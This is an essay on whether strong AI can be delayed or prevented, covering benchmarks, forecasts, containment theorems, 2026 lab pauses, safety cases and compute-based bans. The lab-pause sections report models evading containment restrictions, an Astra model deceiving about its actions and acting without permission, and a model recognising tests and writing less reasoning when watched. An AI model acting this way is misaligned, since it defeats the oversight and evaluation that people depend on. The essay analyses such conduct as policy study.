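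Scores on Tier 4, the hardest problems in the FrontierMath set of research-level mathematics questions, rose almost as fast. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. That November, Epoch AI (2025) reported a record of 19% by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI, which maintains the test, then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish strong models. Scores across those 14 months are not exactly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems during that time.

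METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. By METR's estimates, this rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for a version of Claude tested three years later. Errors evidently don't accumulate as fast as the simple calculation predicts. But a model that fails at half of such tasks isn't reliable, so Marcus is still partly right.

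All these tests have clear goals, and most have answers that a program can check, which also makes a task easy to train for. High scores show that models can do things many people thought were out of reach, but they are much weaker evidence about work in which the goal is vague or success takes months to judge. The ARC Prize Foundation itself does not claim that Astra is AGI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Slow adoption probably explains some of that, and the models available for most of that period were weaker.

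The record doesn't refute LeCun or Marcus, but it makes it risky to predict that current methods will never reach a given ability. LeCun could also be right about pure language models but wrong about the systems developers now build from them, which learn by trial and error and use other software.

### AI that does AI research

AI systems might help overcome these obstacles by doing AI research. They might develop better algorithms, which would reduce the need for chips and power, and they might find whatever scientific idea is missing.

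Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, but its own models made the ratings behind these figures. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic as saying that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean more progress. OpenAI claims in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days. Help Net Security (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

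Cunningham and colleagues ask when such help would make progress accelerate by itself, with no additional people or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. Improvements get harder to find, and they estimate that research effort has had to double each time efficiency doubled to keep up the pace. For the process to accelerate by itself, 4.5 points of extra capability must therefore more than double research effort, a threshold of about 15% per point.

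The real figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, after a period in which its score rose by 16 points. That is a gain of about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, and progress would gradually slow if developers stopped adding people and chips.

The calculation is very rough. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and it covers engineers' own work, which is only part of research. But 9% is the average return since February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. The result also depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which they assume is threefold a year. If another estimate they mention, tenfold a year, were right and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% return.

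Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. If training consisted of two processes that each used half the compute, and AI could improve only one of them, overall efficiency could at most double, because the other process would still need as much compute as before. AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A thousand extra AI researchers might therefore spend much of their time waiting for hardware.

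AI can relieve that shortage indirectly by earning money to buy more compute. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Spending more relieves the shortage more slowly than better algorithms do, because people still have to build the factories and power stations.

### When experts expect strong AI

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. As of July 2026, the combined prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives much later dates. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record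 of predictions, expected it in 2047. Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist thought was 80% likely.

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. The institute requires an AI to outdo 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much more than Clark's event requires. Clark also works for a company that benefits from high expectations. The institute, for its part, thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Even allowing for all this, informed people disagree by decades, and a minority think strong AI may not come this century.

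### Delay and prevention

Shortages of inputs can delay strong AI but probably can't prevent it, because they slow developers' growth without stopping it. Epoch AI thought a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get much more electricity within three to five years. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so models could improve even if the supply of chips stopped growing.

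A missing idea could prevent strong AI until someone finds it. But nobody can tell in advance whether an idea is missing or how long it would take to find. Someone might find it next year, and developers could then apply it immediately on all the hardware built in the meantime.

A government could sensibly hope for a delay and use the time to prepare, but it would be unwise to rely on one, because it can't choose how long the delay lasts and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to shorten it. Shortages also differ from place to place. Local opposition in Ohio or Texas doesn't stop construction in Abu Dhabi, where Epoch AI expects a site for OpenAI to reach the computing power of about two million H100 chips by 2028. To make scarcity last, governments would have to enforce it in every country that could build strong AI.

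## Does the unsolved safety problem slow development?

Nobody knows how to show that a strong AI would be safe, even with enough chips, power and money. If developers refused to continue without a demonstration of safety, the problem would hold them back much as a shortage of those resources does. Some computer scientists argue that such a demonstration is mathematically impossible, which would make the obstacle permanent.

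### The argument from undecidability

In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no single method can answer it correctly in every case. Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953, extends Turing's result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as answering "yes" to at least one input. No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

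Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). Suppose a perfect harm checker existed. For any program, one could write a longer one that first runs the original in isolation, where it can't hurt anybody, and then does something harmful. The longer program does harm only if the original stops. Checking the longer program for harm would therefore show whether the original stops, and Turing showed that no checker can do this for every program. So a perfect harm checker is impossible. A superintelligence could run any program and would respond to data as complex as the world, so Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody could guarantee to contain it. They add that, by Rice's theorem, people may not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

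Roman Yampolskiy, a co-author of the 2015 survey of responses to AGI risk, argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody can fully control an advanced AI. He combines results like Rice's with arguments from other fields. One example is the order "Disobey!" An AI that obeys this order has disobeyed it, and vice versa. The puzzle resembles Whiteley's sentence about Lucas. It shows that this particular order makes no sense, but the problem isn't specific to AI, because even the most loyal human couldn't carry it out.

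### Proof for a single program

These theorems apply to checkers that must handle every possible program. They don't rule out proving that one particular program is safe. For example, a program that only prints a single word will obviously stop.

Alfonseca and colleagues also set a demanding standard for containment. The control strategy has to stop a program when there is reason to predict harm and let it run otherwise. A regulator could drop the second requirement and approve only programs that come with a proof of safety, even though this would mean refusing many harmless ones. The theorem does not rule this out, and developers could write programs in a form that makes such proofs easier.

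One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples supports this reply. Busy beavers are tiny programs that write as many marks as possible before they stop, and no general method can identify them. Among programs with five internal states, the best candidate, found in 1989, stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2016, about 40 others still lacked a proof that they never stop. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed the proofs in 2024 and confirmed the candidate. So people can settle particular cases of an undecidable problem, although settling these took 35 years and an AI model is vastly larger than these programs.

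Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those for train scheduling. They think the same restrictions would make a superintelligence useless, since it would need a general-purpose programming language and would take the state of the world as its input. Their point about language is weak, because people can prove things about individual programs in any language. Their point about input is stronger, because proving that a system will not harm anyone requires a mathematical definition of harm and a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, and nobody has either.

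Current AI models are also hard to prove safe, because nobody designed their billions of weights to be checkable. A provably safe AI would probably have to be a very different kind of system. Nobody knows how to build one that is also highly capable, but the theorems don't show that such a system can't exist.

### No development until proven safe

A rule of "no development until proven safe" would ban current methods indefinitely if "proven" has its mathematical meaning. Development could resume only if someone discovered a way to build AI that could be proven safe. Some people who want to prevent strong AI might welcome that, but they would then have to defend a permanent ban, which is much harder to persuade governments and companies to accept than a temporary one.

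The alternative to proof is to ask for evidence. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people already rely on evidence for ordinary software. Nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, but people have good practical reasons not to worry. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power ask for more. They use safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk.

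Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement of AI "unless and until it can be done safely". A developer can meet such a standard, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and how much evidence is enough. Depending on who decides, the wait could be a few months or decades.

Experts disagree about how long the wait should be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that reducing them that far would take many years of slowdown. Lifland doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to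 make a superintelligence safe.

### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026, both times after its models got around restrictions meant to contain them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it suspended reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

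The second pause began on 20 September and also covered OpenAI's internal use of its frontier models. It ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI indefinitely cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did badly in tests of alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people want. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation affects a product more than the research behind it, since OpenAI hopes to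 train future models from the same base.

Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reported in August that for several weeks it had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. On 30 November it announced a longer delay, postponing pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will extend it if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January. No incident prompted the decision. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

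Concern about safety has therefore slowed some development, but only by weeks. Amodei calls six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The length of the delay is a good measure of how much ground Anthropic might lose to its competitors, but not of how much later strong AI will arrive. Lifland's model of AI progress suggests that postponing the run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. He thinks the actual delay will be slightly longer.

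He expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop later ones. He estimates that if developers kept to this the whole time AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks. Both figures depend on a speculative model, but they illustrate how little a pause achieves if it covers only one step of the work.

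Development has accelerated over the same period. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A six-week delay is small compared with that speedup.

OpenAI also went ahead with releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, even though testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). Astra identified tests as tests about half the time, so its good behaviour in them may not carry over to ordinary use. Testers can also look for warning signs in the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but Astra wrote much less of it when told that someone was reading.

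### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company once committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this pledge. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for external review. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over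 a competitor.

The pledge Anthropic dropped in February could have forced it to stop for as long as a safety problem remained unsolved, while its rivals carried on. When it slowed its own training in August and November, the measures delayed it by a few weeks, at times it chose, and it can end them when it likes. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework similarly allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours.

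Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This condition is much harder to meet than the one in the old pledge, which required the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for its next model. Stopping would now mean giving up the whole project.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It admits that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new and complex behaviour.

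According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for a training run, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert within a set time, the affected run would pause automatically. OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and acknowledged that its new requirements were slowing model releases.

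Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases would stop a dangerous model, even if outside auditors could halt any company whose argument didn't convince them. His main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while under great pressure to let development continue, so their approval might become little more than a formality. He adds that blocking deployment may come too late, and that thieves could steal a company's algorithmic discoveries even if it never built a dangerous model.

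OpenAI's version partly answers the objection about timing, because it applies before and during training. But the objection about pressure applies more strongly to it, because the people with a veto work for the company whose training they would be stopping. A chief scientist might well veto training after an alarming incident, but seems less likely to keep blocking it for years because the evidence remained inconclusive.

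OpenAI wants common standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained of the September pause's "real competitive cost" and doesn't know whether rival labs follow comparable standards. It therefore proposed industry-wide thresholds on 30 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each threshold. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor the model's behaviour. OpenAI can't oblige its rivals to accept these thresholds.

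## Could technical progress as a whole be halted?

A company that stops on its own can be overtaken by its rivals. Halting technical progress everywhere would remove that risk and prevent strong AI, along with every other new invention. Hardly anyone argues for going that far. The best-known case for something close to it, published in the magazine *Wired* in 2000, covered only three fields of technology.

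### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which builds machines out of individual molecules. He worried most that engineered germs and robots could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, so small groups could use them to kill on a huge scale. He expected computers to be powerful enough for human-level machines by about 2030.

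Joy considered two other responses. People could leave Earth, but most would have to stay behind and the rest might take their problems with them. They could also build defences, such as a planetary nanotechnological immune system, but this might malfunction and attack the living things it was meant to protect. That left relinquishment, which he described as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He was encouraged by the American decision to give up biological weapons.

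Joy admitted that compliance would be difficult to check. He thought the difficulty depended on how easily inspectors could tell forbidden work from legitimate work. In 1945, military and civilian nuclear research were reasonably easy to separate, and radioactivity was easy to measure. The new fields had widespread commercial uses, so inspectors would need unprecedented access to companies and computer networks, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets. Joy also wanted scientists to swear an ethical oath and report colleagues who broke the rules.

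One of Joy's premises doesn't fit strong AI as developers now pursue it, because training a frontier model takes more than knowledge. His worry about copying does apply to a finished model.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil shared Joy's fears and had helped to cause them, but he rejected Joy's remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) asks how much technology people should give up. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people, wanted to give up all of it, while Joy wanted to give up certain fields. Kurzweil would give up only specific dangerous products, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

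Kurzweil's main argument is that the good and bad parts of technology are too entangled for anyone to abandon a whole field cleanly. He quotes Kaczynski, and agrees with him, that progress in medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science. Nobody could cancel nanotechnology like a single project, because it results from efforts throughout industry to make things smaller. Kurzweil adds that a broad ban would deny treatments to people with cancer, and that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for a company or country in a competitive world.

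He also expects a ban to drive research underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on dangerous expertise. In his *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, he argues that nobody could stop these technologies without a totalitarian system, and that trying to would hold back defences against them. Max More argues similarly in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* that every government, company and hidden group in the world would have to comply, and that forcing them to would turn a "utopian fantasy" into a "frightening dystopia".

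The point about totalitarianism is convincing against a ban on all research, because inspectors would have to watch every laboratory if any of them might discover something forbidden by accident. The point about underground research is weaker for strong AI, because a data center that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. Secret developers would also lack customers, investors and published research to build on, so they would probably progress more slowly than legal ones do now.

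Kurzweil's evidence that defences can keep up is the history of computer viruses, which he thinks do less than a thousandth as much damage as computers do good. But people improved those defences by learning from attacks they survived, which is impossible if the first serious mistake is fatal. Kurzweil answers that society would respond much more intensely to a lethal threat. That is likely, but the response can still come too late.

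### Would research elsewhere lead to strong AI anyway?

A ban on one kind of technology may eventually fail if other technical progress continues, a problem that a general halt would avoid. *The Future of Humanity* (2009), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development "effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

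The reasoning is that a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as other fields produce better instruments and understanding. Eventually a tiny effort may be enough to finish it, or someone may reach the same capability by a different route. Decisions about research funding would then affect when people obtain a capability but not whether they do.

Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. People might also never develop a technology that they could develop, even though research continued in other fields. A permanent ban on strong AI would have to be an exception of this second kind if other technical progress continued.

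His argument applies better to neglected subjects, which any curious researcher can take up, than to forbidden ones, where a government can punish people for their work. But as the necessary effort shrinks, enforcers have to find smaller and smaller projects. The conjecture sets no time limit, so a ban could last a century without refuting it.

If Bostrom is right and strong AI is possible, only an end to all technological development would reliably prevent it forever. Development might end without anyone deciding to stop it. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes a possible future in which technology stagnates because bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, but governments can't count on this happening.

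### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed differential technological development rather than a halt to technology. This means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, he offered this as an alternative to slowing technological progress as a whole.

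The proposal assumes that governments probably can't prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are many independent powers and limited surveillance, so people evade bans. Bostrom assumes, however, that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order, and that the order matters. For example, a vaccine is much more useful if it arrives before the engineered virus than after it.

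People must also be able to tell in advance which technologies are protective. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that they can in his response to Joy, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*. He pointed out that people still can't say whether cars have been good or bad on balance. His objection is serious for technologies with mixed effects, but a government can decide that vaccines should come before biological weapons without a full account of harms and benefits.

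The principle is harder to apply to AI, because people can use it to argue for either speeding AI up or slowing it down. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and expected it to reduce other risks. Someone who thinks safety researchers need more time could use the same principle to argue for slowing AI and speeding up safety research.

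### What a general halt would have to stop

Almost all the inputs to strong AI have other uses. Nvidia's AI chips were developed from graphics processors for video games, and the factories that make AI chips also make chips for phones. The method that adjusts a model's weights relies on calculus and linear algebra that engineers learn. Data centers run on ordinary operating systems and networks. Joy thought the big advances in information technology came from physicists rather than computer scientists.

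A general halt would therefore have to cover materials science, chip design, software and much of mathematics, including work that nobody intends for AI. Even this would not be enough, because factories could still produce more of today's chips, and companies could use them to train larger models by known methods. To be sure of preventing strong AI, governments would have to limit chip production or training as well. But if they could enforce a limit on training, they would have much less reason to stop everything else.

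Halting technical progress would do enormous harm. Bostrom considers technological innovation the main driver of long-term economic growth. An economy that grows 2% a year is 2.7 times as large after 50 years. Poorer countries could continue to grow for a while by adopting existing technology, but the richest would have little left to adopt. Medicine might even get worse. Joy mentions that overuse of antibiotics has produced resistant bacteria. Without new drugs, doctors would gradually lose treatments they have now. By Bostrom's definition, a permanent "technological arrest" can itself be an existential disaster.

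Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, sees less growth as an advantage and argues for degrowth, a smaller economy with more sharing and redistribution. His thought experiment assumes that programmers can give superintelligent machines whatever goals they like, but that firms compete with almost no legal restraint. Firms grow by retaining what is left of their output after wages, payments to investors, depreciation and taxes. Competition favours firms that cut these deductions, so machines running the firms might push wages down to subsistence or zero, and then stop paying investors too. Pueyo finds some hope in this, because the rich would also have a reason to want a different system.

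His conclusion depends on governments failing to tax and regulate the firms. Supporters of degrowth also disagree about technology, so degrowth would not necessarily stop AI research. If only one country adopted degrowth, others could still build strong AI.

### Could stagnation be more dangerous than growth?

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that stagnation is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. They use "state risk" for the continuing danger of living at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals, for example, create state risk every year they exist. "Transition risk" is the danger of moving to the next level, such as the danger created by carrying out a hazardous experiment.

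Suppose, using invented numbers, that civilisation has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year at its present level of technology and a 0.3% chance at the next, after which it is safe. If it spends 50 years at each level, the total chance of catastrophe is about 18%. If it moves twice as fast, the chance falls to about 10%, because it spends half as long in danger. If it stops at the present level, the yearly risk never ends, so catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. But the total takes about 200 years to reach 18%, so people who care mainly about the next century or two might still prefer to stop.

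Growth might also make people more willing to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which danger first rises with wealth and then falls as richer societies spend more on protection.

Transition risk comes from new experiments. If each experiment has a fixed chance of disaster, faster progress only brings the disaster forward. If haste makes experiments more dangerous, slower progress is safer up to a point. But the growth rate that minimises total risk is still above zero as long as there is any state risk, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PML's *Strategy* (2026).

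How much stagnation matters depends on the yearly risk, which forecasters disagree about. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives two estimates of the yearly chance that a catastrophe or transformative AI will end present conditions, 0.15% from superforecasters and 0.7% from specialists. Over a century, these compound to about 14% and 50%. Because the estimates include AI, they don't measure how dangerous the world would be without it.

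The theory also has critics. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* points out that stagnation might be better if risk is low now and its future peak is very high. Another commenter, discussing *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the paper, argues that fear of rivals can make even a rich society spend heavily on dangerous technology. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* raises strong objections to the earlier version and concludes that it shouldn't change people's views much.

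The argument is much better at showing that a general halt could be dangerous than at showing that AI development should continue, because it concerns progress in all sectors together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration directly adds to risk, and people who want to stop AI think AI is such a case. They could consistently support faster progress on vaccines and clean energy while opposing strong AI. Their opponents can reply with Bostrom's 2002 argument that superintelligence would help reduce other dangers.

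Faster growth also doesn't justify a serious risk of extinction, at least under one common assumption in economics. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who decides whether to accept transformative AI. If additional consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer, even unlimited wealth has limited value, and the planner accepts very little risk however fast the economy would grow. If consumption loses value more slowly, the planner accepts much more risk. This result doesn't refute the argument about state risk, which concerns survival rather than wealth.

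### War and collapse

Technical progress could also stop without anyone choosing to stop it. Turchin and colleagues list war, machine-breaking and a staged small catastrophe among the "destructive" ways to prevent AI. A large war might destroy chip factories and power stations, or interrupt the trade that supplies them. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so even a regional war could delay AI by years.

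Almost nobody proposes halting technical progress as a whole, because doing so would cause the kind of catastrophe that prevention is supposed to avoid. Such a catastrophe might not even slow AI. Governments at war have strong reasons to develop new weapons quickly, and the work can continue after the original reason for it has gone. Joy recalls that American physicists had feared a German atomic bomb but kept working on their own after Germany surrendered. Staging a catastrophe to stop progress would be a crime, and if anyone discovered who had done it, the cause of preventing strong AI would be discredited for a long time.

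### From all technology to AI training

A halt could cover all technical progress, all computing hardware or only frontier AI. A narrower halt would sacrifice much less, but it would leave open more ways to develop strong AI.

| What stops | Main costs | What could still lead to strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| All technical progress | Long-term growth, new medicine, and defences against other dangers | Larger training runs with existing chips and methods, and secret research |
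| Production of all computing hardware | Shortages of replacement chips for phones, cars, hospitals and power grids | Existing computers and better algorithms |
| Training of frontier AI models | The benefits of more capable models | Smaller training runs, better algorithms and better chips |

Halting hardware production would cost far more than halting frontier training, and it could still fail if algorithms kept improving. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues assume. After five years, developers could match a model that now takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about as much as Grok 4, using only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100 chips could do that in about two months. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because researchers also need hardware to test new algorithms. Governments could instead ban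 only better chips and allow replacements for existing ones. This would cost less, but developers could then keep adding chips of the existing kind.

Most current proposals therefore concentrate on AI, and often on the largest training runs. Bostrom thought in 2002 that bans would be especially hard to enforce on technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants. Frontier AI is easier to control because it needs very large data centers and specialized chips from a few suppliers. A ban on frontier training would also directly affect only a few companies, whereas a general halt would face opposition from patients, farmers, armies and most of industry. Turchin and colleagues note that countries outside a technology freeze could use it to their advantage. Those countries would gain less if the freeze covered only one technology.

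Limits on training resemble the narrow relinquishment Kurzweil defends, although giving up strong AI would be a much larger sacrifice than any of his examples. Such limits also leave the problem behind Bostrom's conjecture unsolved, because chips and algorithms would continue to improve, and a limit strict enough to prevent strong AI today might be too loose in a few years.

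## How would a ban limited to training large AI models work?

To ban frontier training, governments would need to define which training runs are forbidden and notice when someone starts one. Most proposals rely on chips for both.

In March 2023, according to Nautilus, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter did not explain how to check that laboratories had stopped. Later that year, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty based on a global cap on the compute used in a training run. A 2025 proposal for a "Compute Pause Button" would put part of the enforcement in the hardware, through tamper-proof limits on FLOP and locks that tie chips to particular models.

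Two later designs for such a ban take different approaches. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement of November 2025 limits what people may do with AI chips. The "hardwired pause" of October 2026 would gradually replace those chips with ones unsuitable for training.

### Why governments would control chips

Chips are easier to monitor than data and algorithms, which people can copy and hide. Someone has to make, ship, house and power the chips, and a frontier training run needs a huge number of them. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley who helped to design the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites projections of one to three billion dollars per frontier model by late 2027. Fithian adds that companies write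 off chip purchases against tax, which leaves a long paper trail.

Few companies can make the chips. In Mint, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, the economist Barry Eichengreen and Fithian point out that only the Dutch firm ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on the German company Zeiss for its mirrors. Only a handful of factories can make the most advanced chips, and the largest producer by far is TSMC in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory for AI processors.

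Governments would probably want to act at a point in this chain where they could restrict AI without also restricting phones and cars. Advanced packaging and fast memory look like the best points. According to *Measured from the feed* (2026), the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips (the processors themselves). A limit on packaging or memory would therefore mostly affect AI, and would disrupt other industries far less than a limit on making advanced logic chips.

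But some AI hardware doesn't need these parts. The American company Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, with the memory on the same silicon. It can train models as well as run them, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. If governments restricted only fast memory, developers would have a good reason to buy these processors instead, so governments would probably have to control the lithography machines and the factories too.

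China is the country most likely to build its own supply chain. Fithian says it can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components, and that the whole country has less AI hardware than OpenAI. The think tank IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from AI chips produced in 2026. Unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200 chip would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. How much the bottleneck limits China therefore depends heavily on what other countries sell, and it will weaken if Chinese companies learn to make the missing parts.

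### The 2025 draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose halting development, possibly for decades, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. They think superintelligence might follow such an AGI within months or a few years.

Their main rule depends on the size of a training run:

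| Training compute | Rule | A model of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Small research models |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring | GPT-3 (3 × 10²³) |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10²⁴), Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶) |

These limits are much stricter than European law, which only places extra duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the draft agreement, nobody could train a new model with even a tenth of that, although companies could keep running the models they already had. A ban of this kind also needs to limit further training of existing models, or developers could continue to improve them through a series of smaller training runs.

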